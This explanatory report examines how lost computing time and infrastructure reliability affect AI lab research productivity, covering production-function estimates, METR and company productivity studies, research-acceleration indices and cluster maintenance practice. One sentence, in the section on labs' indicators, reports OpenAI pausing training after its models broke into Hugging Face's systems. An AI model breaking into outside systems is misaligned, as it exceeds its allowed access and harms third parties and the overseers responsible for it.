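Most research computing goes to experiments and other work before the final training run, so a general loss of computing mostly affects that earlier work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Losing 10% of that computing would have cost about as much as the final training runs of all its released models.

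The estimate is rough. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess the size and length of the largest run, which was for GPT-4.5, at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, this run could have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier, such as Z.ai and MiniMax, to need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's.

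*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports direct measurements for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The project used 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting synthetic data generation. Development, which includes failed runs and tests of settings and data, took 82.2% of that time. Its share was 68.5% for pretraining but over 91% for every stage of post-training, because each final post-training run was small compared with the experiments before it.

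Development had taken about half of the computing in the team's earlier, pretraining-focused work, so the ratio of computing for development to computing for final runs rose from about 1 to 4.6. A change this large at even one institute is a reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the ratio stayed fixed for a decade.

When a lab loses computing time but protects its final training run, its experiments lose a larger share of their computing than the lab as a whole. If the lab loses 10% of its total, all of that comes out of its other work. With OpenAI's 2024 split, experiments and other research would lose about 11% of their computing. For SmolLM3, where experiments, debugging and a restart took 37% of the total, that work would lose 27%. A modest shortage can therefore take away a large part of the experiments in a small project where one run uses most of the computing.

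Hardware faults waste a smaller share of small jobs than of large ones. At the failure rate of Meta's RSC-1 cluster, a test that runs on one node for a day and a half has only about a 1% chance of being interrupted by a fault. Small experiments lose more time to queueing, preemption and bugs in their code.

### Asking researchers

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which a company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast. The company's labour would grow 900-fold, while its computing for experiments and training would grow only at its usual rate.

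Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that computing was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of jobs. The researchers thought that with 900 times the labour, overall progress might be only 2 to 20 times as fast.

These answers give a rough estimate of computing's share, *γ*. In a Cobb–Douglas function, a 900-fold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of 900^(1 − *γ*), so a twofold speed-up implies a computing share of 90%, and a 20-fold speed-up implies 56%. Losing 10% of computing would then reduce research effort by 5.7% to 9.0%. This is close to the result from OpenAI's budget, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The interviews took place in March 2024 with people the interviewers already knew, and the calculation assumes that one formula holds across a 900-fold change. It also treats computing as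 the only limit on speed, although the difficulty of coordinating so many workers would also slow research.

The researchers also described work that computing doesn't limit. They said that small experiments often mainly require time to write the code. A lab that lost some of its computing might run nearly as many of these experiments, at least until the queue became long.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct survey, in which managers would estimate how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling both doubled progress and each input had a share of one half, doubling only the computing would add 50% with close substitutes, 41% with Cobb–Douglas and nothing with strict complements. For reliability, asking about 10% less computing would be more useful, because answers about an increase could be misleading. If researchers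 and computing are strict complements in balance, extra computing adds nothing, but losing computing reduces progress in proportion.

An experiment would provide better evidence than a survey. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. But testing ideas at the scale of the largest models would require enough computing for a frontier training run.

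### Delay that total computing hides

A production function measures how much computing researchers get but not when they get it. Two labs could use the same number of GPU-hours in a month, yet one could get its results days later than the other.

Suppose an experiment takes 8 hours of thought, 8 hours in the queue and 16 hours to run, for a total of 32 hours. Now suppose that 24% of attempts fail at the very end and have to be repeated in full, the same as the share of RSC-1 jobs that ended with a program error. Each attempt has a 76% chance of success, so a result takes 1/0.76, or 1.32, attempts on average. The researcher doesn't have to repeat the thinking, so the average cycle becomes

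8 + 1.32 × (8 + 16) ≈ 40 hours

The cycle is 24% longer. In 90 days, someone who does one experiment after another would finish 54 instead of 67.

The 40-hour figure is an upper bound on the effect of repeated queueing and running, since many failed jobs end early. If all the failed attempts ended within seconds, as many did at the Shanghai lab, only the wait in the queue would be repeated. The cycle would still grow by 8%, to about 34.5 hours, even though the failures would use almost no GPU time.

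Researchers also work on several experiments at once. The number they finish per hour equals the number in progress divided by the hours each one takes. With four experiments in progress that take 32 hours each, a researcher gets one result every 8 hours. If each experiment takes 40 hours instead, the researcher could keep up that pace by having five in progress, as long as the cluster has room for the extra one.

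Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. Ho and Whitfill point out that some advances may have to happen in sequence, however many researchers a lab has. Ten experiments run one after another take about 13 days if each takes 32 hours, and about 17 days if each takes 40. Delay therefore does the most harm near the end of a project, when the team needs one particular answer before it can continue.

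The example leaves out the time needed to notice and diagnose a failure. If a job crashes at 9 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the experiment is delayed by 60 hours, even if other researchers use its GPUs all weekend.

The calculation also assumes that the wait in the queue stays at 8 hours. Under the simple queue formula, losing 10% of capacity on a cluster at 85% load triples the wait, which would lengthen the cycle from 32 to 48 hours. The formula exaggerates waits on large clusters, but it shows how a 10% loss of computing can delay an individual researcher by much more than 10%.

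### Reliability against other limits on progress

Lost computing can slow research without being one of its main constraints, because a lab can, for example, buy more chips. A lab that loses 10% of its computing has to add 11% to what remains to replace it, and AI labs grow by much more than that each year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* shows OpenAI's spending on research computing rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, a rate at which spending grows by 11% in about 65 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and at that rate 11% growth takes 35 days. A steady 10% loss therefore leaves a fast-growing lab about one or two months behind where it would otherwise be.

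How quickly a lab can replace lost computing capacity depends on its size. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a lab investing less than $30 million can rent GPUs almost at once, but the largest expansions need new data centres and chip factories, which take years. Large labs can rent some existing capacity sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing is outside the leading labs, and SpaceX rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google. But extra chips cost money and also develop faults. If a lab spends $9 billion a year on research computing, losing 10% of it costs $900 million, which would pay for a lot of reliability engineering.

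Other inputs may be scarcer than computing. The possible bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues list include high-quality data and human judgement about which ideas to pursue. If a lab has run out of good data or good ideas, recovering lost GPU-hours lets it run more experiments, but it learns little from them.

AI agents could make computing scarcer again, because they write experiments faster than people can and also run on chips themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents supplied all of a lab's labour from the same cluster that runs its experiments, a 10% loss of chips would cut both labour and the computing available for experiments by 10%. Research effort would then fall by 10%, however easily one could substitute for the other.

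Large training runs often have some slack in their schedules. A run that needs 90 days of productive training takes 100 days at an ETTR of 0.90 and about 95 at 0.95. Those five days matter little if the model then spends months in further training and testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, for example, and Epoch AI thinks its training run probably ended in September 2024. But even a few days could matter in a close race, and Epoch AI suggests that market pressure was one reason OpenAI didn't spend longer scaling up GPT-5's training.

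On this evidence, lost computing time is expensive but probably doesn't slow progress much at well-funded labs. If a lab raised the usable share of its computing from 90% to 95%, it would have 5.6% more usable computing, which would add about 3.7% to research effort at a computing share of 67%. Avoiding mistakes in experiments might help more. Forethought asked the five researchers how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment ever had a bug. One said 5%, one said 30%, one said 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and two said 2 to 5 times as fast. Some of them counted a badly chosen question as a bug, and better infrastructure can't fix that. They also thought large runs lost little time to bugs, because teams usually try the code on small runs first.

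## How research productivity in AI labs is measured

Formulas, budgets and researchers' guesses can suggest how much research a lab loses to faults, but a direct answer requires a way to measure research productivity. ETTR and goodput measure only how well the machines run, so a training run can have an ETTR of 97% and still test a bad idea.

Research productivity is progress relative to the resources used, and both are hard to define. Progress could mean code, finished experiments or better models, and resources could mean researchers' time, computing or money. The studies below examine how AI tools affect productivity, not how infrastructure does. A lab could use the same methods to study infrastructure but would face many of the same problems.

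### Counting code

The easiest way to measure research productivity is to count commits and pull requests, which programmers' software already records. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

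That figure doesn't show how much AI contributed, because other things changed at the company too. The team therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Using this method, called difference-in-differences, the team estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. The estimate includes a jump of about 12% when a developer adopted the tools and a further gain that grew with use. The size of the effect is uncertain. When the team estimated a single average effect of adoption, different versions of the method gave results from 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates were statistically weak.

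The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Neither finding shows whether the added code was useful.

The count also didn't measure the strain on code review. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but gradual damage might not have appeared yet.

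Measured productivity also depends on which input is counted. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Pull requests per dollar spent on the agent therefore fell by more than 90%, but pull requests per dollar of total cost probably still rose, since $856 is small compared with a programmer's monthly pay.

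Counts of code can also rise much faster than counts of finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

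| What the study counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

So the same developers were 180% more productive by one count and 30% more productive by another. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

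Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. If both had equal weight in the kind of production function used earlier for computing and labour, multiplying AI's output by 2.8 would raise final output by 24%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

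The study doesn't cover internal software, such as a lab's training code, and most experiments never lead to a release. A lab's nearest equivalent to a release would be a finished experiment that helps the team decide what to do next, but version-control records don't show which experiments do that.

AI labs publish code counts too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. A later company study, described in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, found that commits per engineer had risen about fivefold in six months.

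The same study also shows that junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025. If junior engineers produce less than senior ones, this change would raise average output per engineer even if nobody worked faster. He and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing developers with their own earlier records.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial gives better evidence of cause and effect because it assigns use of the tool by chance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran one in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

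That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

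METR considers these estimates unreliable, mostly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. AI would save about 30% of the total time, but a trial that excluded those three tasks would measure a saving of only 5%.

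The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks, and large open-ended ones that were hard to describe in advance.

METR found other difficulties. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to record how long each task took. Some developers produced work of a different quality with AI, and one didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without it.

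*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of that experiment's data, found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on context, compared with about 6% overall. The author chose some assumptions that favoured high speed-ups, to see how much of the effect selection could hide.

METR is now considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join. It would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

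### Asking people

Surveys are quicker than trials and can cover work that leaves no record in a code repository. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made them 3 times as fast but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gap makes sense because a researcher who can make a plot in a third of the time may make three plots, and the second and third are usually worth less than the first.

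METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that by October, some employees were giving figures as high as 12 times in informal polls on Slack.

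The way a company surveys its staff can affect its conclusions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as part of its argument that the company's models couldn't yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. The report had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence.

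In a survey about infrastructure, researchers will probably remember a weekend lost to a crashed job better than dozens of short waits, even if the waits took more time in total. Scheduler records could correct some of this bias, since they show how long each job waited and when jobs failed.

### The labs' own indicators

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

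Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built its index from internal work records, including Slack messages. The company notes that its own models made the ratings. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% was at AL3 or above.

The index measures who does the work, not how much progress the work produces. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that all need close human direction, then adds 35 minor tasks and hands them to AI. If every task counts equally, AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although the original work is no faster.

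Anthropic also tracks how well its models speed up training code. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

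This test is easy to score, and it compares models fairly because they all start with the same code. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient that code was. Engineers have already spent months working on a lab's real training software, so a model that makes the test program 52 times as fast can't do the same for a large training run, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much the choice of cases affects the result. The company picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither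 figure measures how often the model would be right over a whole project.

In early September 2026, OpenAI also published an update on its efforts to automate research, which Ghaffary mentions alongside Anthropic's index in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said in the update that it had paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Such a pause would lower a lab's measured output for the month, even if its staff and tools were as capable as before.

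Anthropic produced its index and test results itself, and the ratings have not been independently checked. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit outside evaluators. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic wants them to monitor key metrics, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these give less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

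### From faster tasks to faster research

Even an accurate measurement of how much faster people do a task wouldn't show how much faster research goes. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on work that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If half of the work becomes 4 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.6 times as fast. The project can never become more than twice as fast, however large *s* gets, because the other half takes as long as before.

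The experiment in the earlier example took 8 hours of thinking and coding, 8 hours in the queue and 16 hours of running. If AI makes the thinking and coding 4 times as fast, the cycle falls from 32 hours to 26. A researcher who does one experiment after another then finishes 23% more of them, compared with 300% more if the whole cycle were 4 times as fast.

Reliability also becomes more important as AI takes over more of the thinking and coding, because a larger share of the remaining time is spent on the cluster. In that example, failed attempts added 7.6 hours of repeated queueing and running. That made a 32-hour cycle 24% longer, but it would make a 26-hour cycle 29% longer.

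People can be the bottleneck too. Anthropic says human code review has become one as its staff produce more code. Its AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If a researcher already had many agents waiting for attention, results from a faster cluster might have to wait as well.

Estimates differ widely on how much AI would have to raise productivity to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has suggested that the boost would need to be about ten times what the company observes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disputes this and guesses that people working about 5 times as fast would be enough. Redwood interprets a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as putting the figure at around 8 times.

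The disagreement is largely about how much labour matters compared with computing. In a Cobb–Douglas function, making labour *s* times as productive doubles research effort if labour's share is ln 2 / ln *s*. Redwood's figure of 5 corresponds to a labour share of 43%, and 8 corresponds to 33%. If Anthropic's staff were 4 times as productive, its estimate would imply a speed-up of 40 times and a labour share of 19%. The budget estimate in the previous section put computing's share at 67%, which leaves 33% for labour and so best fits the figure of 8. However, a single formula may not hold across such large changes.

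A lab that believes labour's share is 19% should value reliable computing more than one that believes it is 43%. Losing 10% of the cluster reduces research effort by 8.2% if computing's share is 81%, compared with 5.8% if it is 57%.

### Measuring progress itself

Researchers can measure a lab's productivity by how quickly its models improve, rather than by adding up the time saved on individual tasks. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and a figure above twofold considered plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

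METR then made its own estimate, using interviews with staff and data on training, computing and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

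The overall pace can double without AI causing all of the increase. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it by a factor of about 1.7. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in August, although their ranges also include a doubling due to AI.

The measured acceleration depends on the starting period. Suppose a lab's models gained 15 points a year on some index and now gain 28. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast as before. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 20 points, progress is only 1.4 times as fast as normal. METR itself raised this possibility, and also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may be improving faster than on other tasks.

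METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing what is speeding up its research could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether computing or its reliability was holding research back.

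Economists often divide progress into gains from more computing and gains from better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing. If a lab's models improve as much in a year as they would with 10 times the computing, but the lab used only 4 times as much, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

This calculation doesn't show the effect of infrastructure reliability separately. Suppose the lab also raised the productive share of its cluster's time from 80% to 90%, which gives 12.5% more useful training per GPU-hour. If analysts count the GPU-hours the lab paid for, the improvement appears as better algorithms. If they count only the arithmetic that went into training, it appears as more computing, and the algorithmic gain in the example falls from 2.5 to 2.2. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency also depend on which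 models and tests analysts compare.

Scores on a research problem are more direct but can also be misleading. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open problem of whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the supervision closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. But the score overstated how useful the result was to the lab, because people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

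Labs can instead have experts judge finished work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Experts can catch faults that an automatic score misses, such as a pointless question or an unconvincing argument. But their judgement is slow and subjective, and a lab would need many judged projects to notice a change of a few percent.

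### Isolating the effect of infrastructure

None of these measures would show clearly whether a more reliable cluster had helped research, and one obvious measure, the number of jobs submitted, could make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a lab reduces the share of experiments that fail from 24% to 12%. Each result then takes an average of 1.14 attempts instead of 1.32, so researchers submit 14% fewer jobs to get the same number of results.

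A better measure would be the number of usable results per researcher each month, or the time from first submitting an experiment to getting a usable result. The lab would have to define "usable" in advance. It could require that a run finish as planned, pass its checks and answer the question the team wrote down beforehand.

The lab could then copy the method that He and colleagues used for AI tools. Suppose it builds a cluster with better health checks and faster restarts, and moves its teams there in groups over several months. For each team *i* in month *t*, it would estimate

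log(*y*ᵢₜ) = *a*ᵢ + *m*ₜ + *β* × Movedᵢₜ + error

where *y* is the number of usable results per researcher, *a* accounts for lasting differences between teams, and *m* accounts for anything that affects every team in a given month. Moved is 1 once a team is on the new cluster and 0 before that. The coefficient *β* is the effect of moving, and e^*β* − 1 converts it to a percentage.

For example, suppose the first teams to move to a new cluster go from 10 results a month to 13, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, teams still waiting to move go from 8 to 9.6, a rise of 20%. The estimated effect of the move is 1.30/1.20 − 1, or about 8%. A simple before-and-after comparison of the teams that moved would have put the effect at 30%.

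None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison for infrastructure. Meta's study of removing lemon nodes comes closest, but it had no comparison group and counted failed jobs rather than research output.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that a new cluster usually has newer chips. Teams that move would then get faster machines as well as more reliable ones, and the estimate couldn't separate the effects of speed and reliability. To avoid this, the lab would need to use the same type of chip on both clusters or improve the operation of an existing cluster one part at a time.

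The order of the moves also matters, because a lab will probably move its most urgent or most productive teams first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their coworkers beforehand. The equation accounts for a lasting difference like that, but not for teams whose output was already growing faster. The lab could check whether the groups had similar trends before the first move or, better, choose the order at random.

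Moving one team to a new cluster can also help the teams that stay behind. If the departing team accounted for 10% of the old cluster's work and the machines remain, the load falls from 85% to 76.5%. In the simple queue model, the average delay drops from 5.7 times the average running time to 3.3 times. The remaining teams would get results sooner, so comparing them with the team that moved would understate the benefit of the new cluster.

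New clusters often have many faults in their first months, as Prometheus did, and teams need time to adapt their software, so the measured effect of moving to one could be negative at first and grow later. Teams that moved early would then be a poor comparison for those that moved later, because the early teams' output would still be changing. The safest comparison is with teams that haven't moved yet. This choice can make a big difference. He and colleagues' estimates from such comparisons were less than half their main average estimate.

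AI tools make the comparison even harder because they now repair infrastructure as well as write research code. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the cause, which would normally have taken two to three days. If the teams on a new cluster also got better agents, the lab couldn't tell whether the cluster or the agents had made them more productive.

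Researchers may also change what they attempt. On a dependable cluster, a team might replace several short experiments with one long, ambitious one. The number of results would fall even if the research got better, so the lab would also need experts to judge a sample of the work.

The biggest obstacle may be that the effect is too small to detect. Suppose a team's monthly output typically varies by about 30% for reasons unrelated to the cluster. If *N* teams move and *N* don't, and the lab observes them for *n* months before and after, the uncertainty in the estimate is roughly

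2 × 0.30 / √(*nN*)

With 20 teams in each group and six months of data before and after the change, the standard error of the estimated effect is 5.5%. In the previous section, raising the usable share of computing from 90% to 95% increased research effort by about 3.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the lab would need about 360 teams in each group, which is probably more than any lab has.

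Time to a usable result should be easier to study because infrastructure affects it more directly. If the new cluster cut that time by 20% and the measurements were equally noisy, 20 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The lab would learn how much waiting it had avoided, but not how much its research had improved.

A lab could also run a randomized trial on a single cluster. The scheduler could randomly assign each new job to one of two recovery systems, such as the existing one and one with faster restarts, without telling the researchers. They couldn't hold back their important experiments, as the developers in METR's trials did, because they wouldn't know which system a job would get. With thousands of jobs a day, the lab could detect small differences in how long results take.

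The trial would miss some benefits, because researchers who didn't know their system was more reliable wouldn't plan more ambitious experiments or stop checking their jobs at night. If those changes matter most, only the slower and noisier comparison between teams could reveal them.

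## Speed against care in running and changing infrastructure

Any repair or upgrade, including installing a better recovery system, changes machines that researchers are using. Known faults stay in place longer if a lab makes these changes slowly, but making them quickly risks adding new faults.

### Changing a cluster while it runs

Meta lists more than 30 maintenance operations on its training clusters, 50 components that its engineers update, and thousands of disruptive tasks a day. It considers shutting down a whole cluster to update everything at once, as a small lab often can, too risky and impractical at its size. Its engineers instead update a few servers at a time, so servers in one cluster can run different versions of the low-level software for a while. The software inside a job stays the same on every machine, which is easier because that software restarts quickly, while low-level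 components often take hours to install or need a reboot.

In a staged rollout, engineers install an update on a small group of machines first and continue only if those machines stay healthy. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, the release engineer Vashishtha (2026) describes rollouts that take two weeks to reach every region. No two zones in a region update on the same day, and the largest zones go last. This pace also delays repairs. If a fix reaches machines evenly over two weeks, the average machine runs with the fault for another week.

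The first group has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If a bad update breaks a share *q* of the machines that receive it, the chance of seeing at least one failure among *n* machines is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If an update breaks 1% of machines, a pilot group of 100 machines has a 63% chance of including at least one that breaks, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance. But a pilot group can miss faults that appear only when hundreds of chips communicate under full load, or after hours of sustained work. Vashishtha's team therefore runs every release on separate test machines for a few days before the rollout begins.

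Automatic checks can also stop a good update. Six days into one rollout, the checks froze it because too many machines in one zone had rebooted uncleanly. Those machines had hung hours before the update reached them, and the reboot only exposed the problem. If 30 of a zone's 1,000 machines are already stuck and an update breaks 5 more, the raw failure rate is 3.5%, but the update caused only 0.5%. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were unhealthy before the update, and finished the rollout nine days later.

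Rolling back to an earlier version is harder for infrastructure than for ordinary software. Some updates change a machine in ways that engineers can't simply undo, and an old version of one component may not work with a new version of another. The team moves its test machines to the new release and back 20 times over four days, and approves the release only if both the upgrade and the rollback work.

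Testing each part separately isn't enough either. One firmware update lowered the power limit of each accelerator to keep full racks within their power budget. It passed every component test, but a test of the whole system showed that it made training steps 5% slower. The firmware team had expected and accepted the slowdown, but hadn't told the people responsible for the performance tests. Vashishtha's team shipped the previous version instead, which caused a three-day delay. Without the system test, jobs across the fleet could have run 5% slower with no interruptions to reveal the slowdown.

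### How many machines to take out at once

Meta updates its clusters using a method it calls maintenance trains. Engineers take one small group of servers out of service at a time and apply all the waiting updates, while the rest of the cluster stays available. They repeat this until they have updated every group. Larger groups take more capacity out of use, but smaller ones cause more interruptions for jobs, so Meta's engineers and AI teams choose the size together.

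A simple model shows how the two costs balance. Let *x* be the share of the cluster in each group, *T* the time for a full cycle, and *c* the training time lost whenever one group replaces another. Suppose one job uses all the available machines and one group is always out of service. The job then stops 1/*x* times per cycle, and the share of capacity lost is about

*x* + *c*/(*xT*)

This has the same form as checkpoint overhead and is smallest when *x* = √(*c*/*T*). With a 30-day cycle and 15 minutes lost at each stop, the best group size is 1.9% of the cluster. Maintenance then uses 3.7% of capacity, half from idle machines and half from interruptions. If each stop loses an hour, the best group size and the total loss both double. Faster restarts therefore reduce the capacity lost to maintenance as well as to failures. A cluster full of small jobs loses less capacity, since each change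 of group stops only the jobs on the machines involved.

OpsPlanner, a scheduling program at Meta, puts overlapping operations in order and checks that each machine has the right updates before it returns to service. It handles about a million operations a day. Meta also has emergency trains for urgent repairs.

### Updating the code of a running job

Engineers also change the code of a long training run partway through. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs ran in 28 separate stretches over 10 days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept adjusting the algorithm.

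Wan and colleagues explain that ByteRobust, ByteDance's recovery system, sorts these changes by urgency. It stops training immediately for an urgent change, such as a bug fix. A less urgent change, such as a new optimization, waits for the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. If no failure comes within a set period, 24 hours by default, ByteRobust stops the job and makes the change.

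Waiting for a failure to make a change works best for large jobs, because they fail more often. If failures occur at random with a mean time of *M* hours between them, the chance of none in 24 hours is e^(−24/*M*). At Llama 3's rate of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, the chance is 0.04%, so almost no change that can wait a day would need its own stop. For a job on 1,024 GPUs that fails every 29 hours, the chance is 44%. Lockwood notes that the 47 planned interruptions in Llama 3's training were for hardware and firmware updates or changes to the training itself. If all of these could have waited for a failure, the job would have stopped about 10% less often.

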